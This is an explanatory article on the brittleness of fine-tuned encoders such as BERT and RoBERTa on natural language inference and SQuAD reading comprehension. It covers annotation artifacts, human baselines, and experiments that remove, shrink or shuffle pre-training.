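# Brittleness of fine-tuned pre-trained language models on inference and reading comprehension

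## The two tasks and how models are fine-tuned for them

Natural language inference and reading comprehension are two standard tests of how well a computer program handles the meaning of written text. In natural language inference (NLI), the program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. In reading comprehension, the program reads a passage and a question and answers the question, usually by marking a span of words in the passage. From 2018, the usual way to build such a program was to take a pre-trained language model, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the task.

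Fine-tuned models score close to people on both tasks, and higher than people on some datasets. Yet many of these models fail on examples that differ from their training data in ways that barely affect human readers. Researchers call this brittleness. Several proposed explanations start with how people wrote the examples in these datasets.

### The tasks and their scores

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates NLI with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The premise entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

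That last label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic would be two compatible events, and the right label would be neutral. NLI is usually scored by accuracy, the share of pairs labeled correctly. With three labels in roughly equal numbers, guessing gives an accuracy of about a third.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives a reading comprehension example with a short passage about the weather, which describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct span is the word "gravity".

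A span can be partly right, so answers get two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the marked span is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model marks only "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between human annotators. Without the article, the reference has four words and the prediction has two.

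- Precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, is 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, is 2/4 = 1/2.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 1/2 / (3/2) = 2/3.

The same answer has an exact match score of 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

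### How people wrote the examples

Four datasets recur in this literature. The oldest is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 sentence pairs, 550,152 of them for training. Bowman and colleagues took the premises from captions of photographs. About 2,500 online workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions for the same photograph: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. Counting the original writer's label, at least three of the five labels agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

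Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on more varied text. Their Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five genres occur in the training data. Test pairs from those five form the "matched" set, and pairs from the other five form the "mismatched" set, which is a mild test of performance on unfamiliar text.

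The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) began with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers read a paragraph, asked up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. Version 1.1, the one in common use, has 87,599 training questions.

Every question in that version has an answer in its passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that this makes the task too easy, because a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it. For SQuAD 2.0, they paid workers to write 53,775 on-topic questions that the paragraph does not answer but that have a tempting wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle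 Protection Act. The unanswerable question asks for the treaty's name, and the Act is the tempting wrong answer. The SQuAD 2.0 training set has 130,319 questions, of which a third are unanswerable, compared with about half in the development and test sets.

The way workers write hypotheses leaves patterns in the data. A worker who must quickly write a false sentence about a caption can choose one that would be false for almost any caption. In one SNLI pair, the caption describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", which would contradict nearly any caption in which a man does something. Bowman and colleagues found a few workers reusing one sentence for many captions and warned them against it. They also observed that hypotheses tended to be as short as possible, at around seven words. To write a true sentence, workers may replace a specific word with a more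 general one, such as "dogs" with "animals", and to write a neutral one, they may add a purpose or detail, like the stick in the example above.

Having few writers can also introduce patterns into the data. MNLI's 387 annotators averaged over a thousand pairs each, which gave them ample opportunity to develop habits. Both NLI corpora keep each premise within one split, but neither paper describes a split by writer, so the same person's habits can appear in both training and test data. Such patterns are called annotation artifacts, and later experiments measured how well they alone predict the label.

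Questions have their own regularities. A worker who writes with the paragraph in view tends to stay close to its wording, even without copying it. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, from hand-chosen features such as shared words and grammatical paths. It found the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time, although its overall F1 was only 51.0. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, but of 100 such questions that were sorted by type, half relied on a negation, an antonym or a swapped name, number or date. A model might learn to spot these few devices.

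### From masked words to labels

Most of the other models descend from BERT. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer encoder, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens, to its left and right. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

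Pre-training needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% as they were. In a text of 200 tokens this means 30 picked positions, of which on average 24 carry the mask, 3 a random token and 3 the original. At each picked position the network assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

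loss = − Σ log p(original token at position i | altered text),

where the sum runs over the picked positions. The mixture of replacements is there because the mask token never occurs during fine-tuning, and a network that had only ever made predictions at masks would face an unfamiliar input later. BERT had a second exercise as well, to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the original document. The text came from books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in all.

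Fine-tuning for NLI starts from the pre-trained weights. The input is a single sequence made up of an opening marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a final separator. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text. Because the premise and hypothesis share a sequence, every layer can relate words in one to words in the other.

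The final vector at the opening marker, C, stands for the whole pair. A new matrix W, with one row per label, turns it into three scores z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is 0.41 if the pair is an entailment and 2.41 if it is a contradiction. Training then changes W and all the pre-trained weights slightly to lower the loss. For BERT-base, W has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 entries, so nearly all the fine-tuned model's weights started from pre-trained values. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times in batches of 32, which for MNLI comes to about 37,000 updates.

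The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If hypotheses about sleeping men are nearly always contradictions in the training data, fine-tuning can lower the loss by teaching the model to associate sleeping men with contradiction, as well as by improving how it compares the two sentences.

For reading comprehension the sequence holds the question and then the passage, and the new parts are two vectors, S for starts and E for ends. With T_i as the final vector of token i,

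p(answer starts at i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j),

and the formula for the end is the same with E. The loss adds the cross-entropy of the correct start to that of the correct end. At test time the model scores each candidate span from i to j as S·T_i + E·T_j, with j no earlier than i, and returns the highest. For SQuAD 2.0, BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the opening marker. It returns a real span only if that span's score beats the no-answer score by a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the development set.

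### Scores beside human baselines

The last systems without a pre-trained language model provide a baseline. ESIM, a recurrent network that was among the best on SNLI in 2017, scored 72.3% on MNLI's matched test set when Williams and colleagues tested it. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported in their 2018 paper that DocQA, a reading comprehension system of the same period, had a test F1 of 81.0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 62.3 on SQuAD 2.0. BERT-large scored much higher on all three, but other systems had already made some of these gains. On MNLI, the best system before OpenAI's first GPT model scored 80.6%, and GPT scored 82.1%. On SQuAD 1.1, one entry that combined several models already had an F1 of 91.7 in December 2018.

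In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed its training. They dropped next-sentence prediction, chose new masks each time a text was repeated, used much larger batches and increased the amount of text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. The extra text accounted for the smaller part of the gain. With only BERT's sources but about three times as many training sequences, their large model scored 89.0% on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT. More text and longer training added another 1.2 points.

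*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed the architecture by giving each token separate vectors for content and relative position, so that the weight the model gives one word when processing another depends on both. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) replaced masked-word prediction with a task in which a smaller network fills the masked positions with plausible words and the main network marks every token as original or replaced.

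| | MNLI matched, accuracy | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (test) | 72.3 | – | – |
| DocQA (test) | – | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 90.9 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 94.6 | 89.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.1 | 95.5 | 90.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 90.6 | – | 88.4 |
| People (test) | 92.0 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The scores from BERT to DeBERTaV3 are on development sets, and those marked "test" are on test sets, so differences of a few tenths mean little. In this table, the encoders score above the human figure on both versions of SQuAD and about a point below it on MNLI.

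How much a comparison with human scores means depends on who the people were. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) is the source of the human score for MNLI. Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, collected five labels for each of 500 test pairs and took the majority. They reasonably call the result conservative. Where all five workers agreed, their answer was correct in 98.5% of matched pairs, against 96.4% for BERT-large on the same subset. The workers also had only 20 examples to learn from, while BERT was fine-tuned on 393,000. BERT-large fine-tuned on only 500 examples scored 61.8%.

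SQuAD's human baselines are less reliable. For version 1.1, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers, so any disagreement about where a span should end counted as a human error. The original paper gives a test F1 of 86.8 by this method, and the later figure for version 1.1 is 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, puts human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7 by another method. These estimates differ by more than the scores of BERT-large and DeBERTa-large do. Version 2.0 has a more reliable baseline, a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question.

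Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the best systems outscore people by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, but they doubt that either margin shows superior reading. The workers behind the human scores were modestly paid and under time pressure, with a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes for version 1.1. A fine-tuned model can also pick up correlations that hold in both training and test data, which a person new to the task has no chance to learn. Part of a model's lead could therefore come from learning the annotators' habits. The objection is fair, but it weakens the claim that models are "superhuman" more than the evidence that they improved, because the human baselines stayed fixed while the models' F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose by almost 30 points.

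Interest in encoders has since moved away from these two tasks. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduces ModernBERT and emphasizes its speed, memory use and input length. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens with 30% of them masked, and it accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. The paper's main comparison includes GLUE, a collection of language tasks that contains MNLI and that many regard as saturated. The rest of the comparison covers document retrieval and computer code, and SQuAD is not included.

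Encoders are still widely used because they take little compute to run, and encoder-based NLI classifiers still serve as components of larger systems. For example, in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) use entailment and contradiction scores to find planted commands in retrieved text and remove them before a large language model reads it.

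### Three meanings of brittleness

The word "brittle" covers three different findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

A model relies on a shortcut when it applies a rule that predicts the labels in a dataset but is not the inference the task requires, such as answering any "when" question with the nearest date. This may not lower its accuracy on a test set written in the same way as the training set. To detect the shortcut, researchers need examples on which it gives the wrong answer.

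Loss under distribution shift is a fall in score, whatever its cause, when the test examples were produced differently from the training examples. In an early example, ESIM trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched genres, which were absent from its training data. RoBERTa and DeBERTa show no gap between the two. On SNLI, the same ESIM model scored 60.7%, while an ESIM trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. The MNLI genres share one project's instructions and pool of annotators, which SNLI does not, so a shortcut that came from those annotators would still work on the mismatched genres but might fail on SNLI. But SNLI's captions also differ from other prose in style and content, so the 26-point gap does not prove that ESIM used such a shortcut.

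Loss under adversarial inputs is a drop in score on examples that a person or program has written or altered to make a model fail while people still answer correctly. A successful attack shows that such inputs exist, but not how often they would occur naturally. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues distinguished this loss from shortcuts, listing answer-type matching as one weakness of SQuAD models and sensitivity to distracting sentences as another. They added that models trained on similar distracting sentences were no longer easy to fool with them, so at least some of that weakness came from gaps in the training data.

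## Experiments that remove, shrink or scramble pre-training

A fine-tuned model's score on MNLI or SQuAD could come from what the model learned in pre-training or from the labelled examples. The balance matters for brittleness because the habits of the people who wrote the examples have more influence on what the model learns if most of its ability comes from those examples. Researchers have tried to measure the balance by removing pre-training, shrinking the pre-training text to a few megabytes and scrambling its word order.

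### Training from scratch

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer built like BERT-base from random weights on all the labelled examples. After 500,000 updates, it had an F1 of 14.9 on SQuAD 1.1 and an accuracy of 66.3% on MNLI. With the usual pre-training, BERT-base reached an F1 of 86.5 on SQuAD.

Much of the gap of nearly 72 points may reflect a failed training run rather than the contribution of pre-training. Trained on the same questions, the logistic regression described above reached 51.0 and DocQA, which used pre-trained word vectors, reached 81.0, so models can learn far more from these questions than the transformer did. A deep transformer that starts from random weights can settle on a poor solution. Aksoy, Ahmetoğlu and Güngör (2020) reported one such solution on SQuAD 2.0 in *Hierarchical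 Multitask Learning Approach for BERT*. Their BERT-base without pre-training predicted that every question was unanswerable, so its F1 of 51.0 was just the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set.

The MNLI scores of models trained from scratch vary too much to serve as a fixed baseline. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, got 31.8% from RoBERTa-base with random starting weights, slightly worse than guessing. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, got 65.7% from the same architecture. Sinha and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes for each model, while Krishna and colleagues used a single setting for RoBERTa, so the 34-point difference probably comes from the training procedure.

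Other networks score even higher without a pre-trained language model. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) trained the architecture of the first GPT model from scratch in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* and reached 75.7% on MNLI, compared with 81.8% after pre-training. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) list 78.1% for the recurrent network ESIM, about six points more than Williams and colleagues had measured. Their own BERT-base scored 67.9% from scratch and 84.5% with pre-training. Pre-training also improved its performance on HANS, a challenge set for one suspected shortcut.

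The estimated value of pre-training for MNLI performance therefore depends on the baseline. It is 16.6 points against BERT-base trained from scratch but 6.4 points against ESIM, and GPT gained 6.1 points over its own run from scratch. The smaller figures are better estimates of what pre-training adds beyond what a model can learn from labelled examples. The ESIM comparison is still imperfect because ESIM normally starts from word vectors learned on unlabelled text, which is a modest form of pre-training.

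### Learning curves and codelength

Pre-trained models still need many labelled examples. Yogatama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and a recurrent network built on ELMo, an earlier pre-trained language model, on growing portions of the SQuAD and MNLI training sets. On both tasks, both models came close to their final scores after about 40,000 examples, which is nearly half of SQuAD's training set but only a tenth of MNLI's. Yogatama and colleagues call this number surprisingly high for models that had already learned from so much text. Training on that many examples also gives a model plenty of opportunity to pick up annotation artifacts.

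Two models can end with similar scores although one of them learned much faster. To capture the difference, the same researchers proposed a measure called online codelength. For a dataset A of N examples with inputs x and labels y, it is

ℓ(A) = log₂|Y| − Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i; W_{i−1}), summed from i = 2 to N,

where |Y| is the number of possible labels and W_{i−1} stands for the model's weights after training on the first i − 1 examples.

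The formula gives the length of a message. Suppose Alice has all the inputs and labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first label with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Alice and Bob then train identical models on that example, and she uses the model's probabilities to encode the next label. They retrain with each new label, using the same procedure and random seed so that their models stay identical.

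Encoding a correct label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that label. With three NLI labels, a uniform guess takes 1.58 bits. A correct label takes only 0.15 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but 3.32 bits if the model gives it 0.1. A model that predicts well after a few examples needs fewer bits for all the remaining ones, so a short code means the model learned quickly.

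Retraining after every example would take too long, so Yogatama and colleagues retrained after blocks of 10,000 SQuAD questions or 40,000 MNLI pairs and used the equal-probability code for the first block. BERT's codelength was 102.4 kilobits for SQuAD and 89.3 for MNLI, compared with 113.0 and 132.2 for the ELMo model. Training BERT first on several other labelled tasks, including other question-answering datasets, raised its final F1 on SQuAD only from 86.5 to 87.1 but reduced its codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. Much of that reduction came from the first block, which the model could now predict without having seen a SQuAD question.

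The published values are safer for ranking models than as literal message lengths. Encoding the labels of the first 40,000 MNLI pairs with equal probabilities takes 63 kilobits. After that, every wrong prediction adds at least one bit, because the correct label can't have had a probability above one half. With BERT's usual error rate of about 16%, the other 353,000 pairs would add at least 56 kilobits. The total would be about 120 kilobits, well above the published 89.3.

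### Pre-training on the task's own text

Krishna and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of pre-training depends on outside text. In their method, called self-pretraining, they start with random weights and train a model on the task's own training sentences without labels, then fine-tune it on the same sentences with labels. The model sees no other text, so any improvement over training from scratch must come from the extra training on those sentences.

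Their main model was ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million weights and learns by marking replaced words, the exercise that DeBERTaV3 later adopted. MNLI supplied 65 megabytes of text and SQuAD 19, compared with 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia for the standard version. They expressed the result as a benefit ratio:

benefit = (self-pretrained score − from-scratch score) / (standard score − from-scratch score).

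A benefit of 0 means that self-pretraining added nothing, and 1 means that it did as well as standard pre-training.

- On MNLI the three scores were 78.39 with self-pretraining, 65.49 from scratch and 82.29 with standard pre-training. The benefit is 12.90 / 16.80, or 77%.
- On SQuAD the F1 scores were 63.01, 15.82 and 75.96. The benefit is 47.19 / 60.14, or 78%.

Across ten classification datasets, the average benefit was 104%, and self-pretraining beat standard pre-training on seven of them. MNLI had the second-lowest benefit, which suggests that outside text matters more for inference than for sorting news articles by topic.

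Pre-training on an equal amount of random Wikipedia text gave 78.64% accuracy on MNLI, slightly more than pre-training on MNLI's own text. Krishna and colleagues also split the MNLI training set in two, pre-trained models on each half, and fine-tuned them on either half. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 76.5% in all four combinations, and using the same half twice gave no consistent advantage. The benefit of pre-training therefore did not come simply from seeing the fine-tuning examples in advance.

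Two years earlier, Aksoy and colleagues obtained a similar result with BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1. F1 was 12.1 without pre-training, 60.6 after pre-training on SQuAD's passages and 85.4 for standard BERT, so pre-training on the passages gave 66% of the standard benefit. Pre-training on a similarly small sample of Wikipedia gave an F1 of 60.5. Since SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, this comparison shows little about how the type of text matters.

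A bad run from scratch inflates the benefit ratio. For RoBERTa-base on MNLI, the reported benefit is 88%, but it was calculated from the 31.8% from-scratch score that looked like a failed run. With the 65.7% that Sinha and colleagues got from the same architecture, the benefit would be 62%. The comparison with ESIM, an older network, is even less favorable to self-pretraining. ESIM's 78.1% on MNLI is almost the same as the self-pretrained ELECTRA-small's 78.4%, so self-pretraining mostly brought a transformer up to the older network's level, and gaining the next 3.9 points required outside text.

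Sentence order in the pre-training text made a large difference. After pre-training on MNLI's text, ELECTRA-small averaged 78.3 on GLUE, close to the standard version's 79.4. When Krishna and colleagues shuffled the sentences, separating premises from their hypotheses, the average fell to 62.8. It recovered to 76.3 when they grouped sentences with similar words but kept the original pairs apart. A related sentence nearby makes it easier to fill a gap in a sentence, and learning to use that related sentence is part of what NLI requires.

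Two models with similar accuracy can fail on different examples. Krishna and colleagues measured this by the share of test examples that exactly one of two models gets right. On MNLI, this share was 6.4% for two separately fine-tuned copies of the standard ELECTRA-small, 6.9% for two self-pretrained copies, and 14.8% for a self-pretrained and a standard model. The standard model's accuracy was only 3.9 points higher than the self-pretrained model's, so the standard model alone was right on about 9.4% of the examples and the self-pretrained model alone on about 5.5%.

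The models still shared many errors. They differed on fewer examples than the roughly 32% expected if their errors had been independent. Combined, the two models scored 82.3%, the same as a pair of standard models.

### Pre-training on shuffled words

Shuffling the words within each sentence removes most of the grammar but keeps the same words together. Sinha and colleagues shuffled all 16 gigabytes of a books and Wikipedia corpus this way, moving every word out of its original position. They pre-trained RoBERTa-base on the result and then fine-tuned it on MNLI in normal word order. Milder versions kept some runs of two, three or four words intact. In a harsher version, they drew words at random according to their overall frequency, so neighbouring words were unrelated, although names of people and places stayed whole.

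The table gives accuracy on MNLI's matched set and the share of the pre-training gain that each version kept, calculated the same way as the benefit ratio. The last column shows results from a grammar test without fine-tuning. The researchers hid the verb in a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and checked whether the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". Guessing would be right half the time.

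| Pre-training of RoBERTa-base | MNLI, % | Share of gain kept | Verb agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 100% | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 83.8 | 89% | 66.9 |
| Shuffled, runs of three words kept | 83.8 | 89% | 64.6 |
| Shuffled, runs of two words kept | 83.5 | 87% | 61.3 |
| Shuffled, single words | 82.6 | 83% | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 31% | 65.4 |
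| None | 65.7 | 0% | – |

Fully shuffling the word order of the pre-training text lowered scores by 3.4 points on MNLI but by 32 points on verb agreement. A high MNLI score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned English grammar in pre-training. Normal pre-training added 20.4 points on MNLI. Pre-training that preserved only word frequencies and names added 6.2 of those points, preserving which words share a sentence added another 10.7, and word order added the remaining 3.4.

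When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well as the pre-training text and tested on normal sentences, accuracy on MNLI fell noticeably further than when they shuffled only the pre-training text, so the models had been learning some word order from the labelled examples. Accuracy could still exceed 80%, which means that much of MNLI requires little knowledge of word order.

The network needs information about word positions, even if the word order is unnatural. When Sinha and colleagues removed RoBERTa-base's position vectors and pre-trained it on normal text, it scored only 63.4%, less than with no pre-training. Without position vectors, RoBERTa's input is an unordered collection of words, with nothing to mark which of them belong to the premise.

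Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training helps mostly through statistics about which words occur together, and that word order in the pre-training text matters little. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They found that models pre-trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order. One reason is that sentence length and word frequency are related, which leaves a faint trace of order even when the shuffling separates the pieces of words. They also found language tasks outside GLUE that require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn in fine-tuning. This second finding is largely consistent with Sinha and colleagues' data. Shuffling did little damage on MNLI, which has 393,000 labelled pairs, but that result may not carry over to tasks that depend on word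 order or have few examples.

### How much text and how many steps

More pre-training helps, but on MNLI the gains shrink quickly. BERT's developers fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT-base from different stages of pre-training. MNLI accuracy was almost one point higher after 1 million steps than after 500,000. A million steps cover BERT's 3.3 billion words about 40 times, so the second 500,000 steps only gave the model more passes over the same text.

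In *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019), Baevski, Edunov and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training text while holding the number of updates at 600,000. Their transformer learned to predict each word from all the words before and after it. Increasing the web text 32-fold, from 562 million to 18 billion tokens, raised accuracy on MNLI only from 81.7% to 82.3%. On RTE, an entailment dataset with about 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.4%, with a dip at an intermediate amount of text.

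The kind of text mattered more than the amount. The same model scored 80.4% on MNLI and 54.2% on RTE when pre-trained on 4.5 billion words of news, both lower than with 562 million tokens of web text. The news came as separate sentences, while the web text kept its paragraphs. Baevski and colleagues think this probably explains the lower scores, since both tasks compare two texts. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that related sentences should stay together.

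In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar and meaning, partly by training small classifiers on its vectors to recognise features such as parts of speech. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words of pre-training gave 90% of the possible improvement on these classifiers. When the task was to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, the models pre-trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and more text added only 6 points.

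Scores after fine-tuning followed a different curve. Zhang and colleagues used five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, including RTE and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. On most of the five, scores rose fastest above 1 billion words of pre-training text and were still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later gains come from knowledge of the everyday world. Only one of their tests of specific features improved substantially between 1 and 30 billion words, and it requires such knowledge, because the model has to decide what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not make this clear.

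This seems to conflict with MNLI's flat curve, but the size of the fine-tuning data may explain the difference. A model fine-tuned on 393,000 labelled pairs can learn much of what it needs from them, so it depends less on pre-training than a model fine-tuned on 2,500. Baevski and colleagues' results on RTE and MNLI fit this explanation, since they come from the same pre-trained models.

The effect of pre-training on less text may depend on how many times the model passes over it. Zhang and colleagues point to contrary results from T5, another pre-trained transformer, which did about as well on such tasks with 500 million words as with 34 billion. All the T5 models trained for the same number of steps, while the small RoBERTa models stopped early. The public RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages that weren't in the smaller models' data, so its lead isn't due to quantity alone.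 For reading comprehension, Zhang and colleagues cite a French experiment in which a model pre-trained on 100 megabytes of text answered questions about as well as models pre-trained on much more.

### Three explanations of the gain

These experiments provide evidence about three explanations of why pre-training raises scores. Pre-training may transfer knowledge about language and the world from the pre-training text to the task. Predicting words may train useful ways of processing text, whatever the text says. Or pre-training may simply give the network better starting weights for fine-tuning. Each explanation could account for part of the gain.

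The clearest evidence that pre-training does more than supply knowledge comes from tasks where outside knowledge is useless. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, tested transformers on Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with very long inputs, such as images given as a sequence of pixels. Models trained from scratch until their validation scores stopped improving averaged 74.3%. Pre-training them first on the task data itself (self-pretraining) raised the average to 86.2%, and a clear gain remained when both methods used the same amount of computation.

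One task is to evaluate nested lists of operations on digits, such as maximum and median. The digits are random, so the network can rarely infer a hidden one from its neighbours, and there are no facts to transfer. Self-pretraining still raised accuracy from 47.9% to 61.5%. So a network trained from scratch can stop improving well below the accuracy its architecture can reach, as is suspected of the SQuAD runs.

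The effect of the exercise is harder to separate from that of better starting weights. Krishna and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn words is a partial test, because the network can learn almost nothing about context from such words. Pre-training on them still added 6.2 points on MNLI. Better starting weights could explain that gain, though the model may also have learned from the names and from how pieces of words fit together.

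The pre-training task also matters when the text stays the same. BERT's developers pre-trained one version of BERT-base to predict each word only from the words to its left. It scored 1.8 points lower on MNLI and 10.1 F1 points lower on SQuAD than a version pre-trained to predict masked words. But the left-to-right version couldn't use the words to the right during fine-tuning either. Adding a new recurrent layer that reads in both directions recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points on SQuAD, so most of that loss came from not seeing the words to the right, and at most about 3 points came from weaker pre-training.

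Knowledge transfer remains the best explanation for the gains that pre-training on small corpora doesn't reproduce. For ELECTRA-small, those gains were 3.9 points on MNLI and 13 points of F1 on SQuAD, although the standard model was also pre-trained on far more varied text. The case for transfer is stronger when labelled examples are few, as on RTE, and strongest when there are none. Krishna and colleagues cite GPT-3, a much larger language model that can perform tasks without any fine-tuning. Better starting weights for fine-tuning cannot explain that ability.

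## Tests with part of the input deleted or shuffled

Researchers delete or shuffle information a person would need to answer, to test how well annotators' habits alone predict the labels. For instance, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" is true of a photograph without reading the caption. If a model given only such hypotheses still labels them correctly much more often than chance, the dataset lets it predict labels without making the inference.

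Researchers can delete or shuffle part of the input before training, to see how much information about the answer remains in the altered examples. They can also train a model on intact examples and alter only the test examples, to see how the model reacts when information is missing. Both tests are informative only if the change removes information that people need to find the answer, which some well-known experiments failed to do.

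### Labels from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed the premises and trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of examples correctly on SNLI's test set, 53.9% on MNLI's matched set and 52.3% on its mismatched set. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI with a recurrent network. A pre-trained encoder does not necessarily score higher, since ELECTRA-small got 61.6% on SNLI when Román Jaimes (2025) repeated the test in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*.

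To find the words that give labels away, Poliak and colleagues calculated

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses examined, always in a contradiction, so its score for that label was 1. "Sleeping" scored 0.88. Of the ten words listed for contradiction, three refer to sleep and four ("Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty") say that someone or something is absent. "Cat" is also on the list, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many photographs of dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones add details with words such as "tall" and "because".

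A word can reliably indicate a label and still be rare. Most hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, but only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions contain the word. The classifiers' accuracy therefore comes from many cues, each covering a few examples. Sentence length is another cue. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

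Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions to workers, which include the example of the two dogs. Its sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers to generalise nouns and add purposes.

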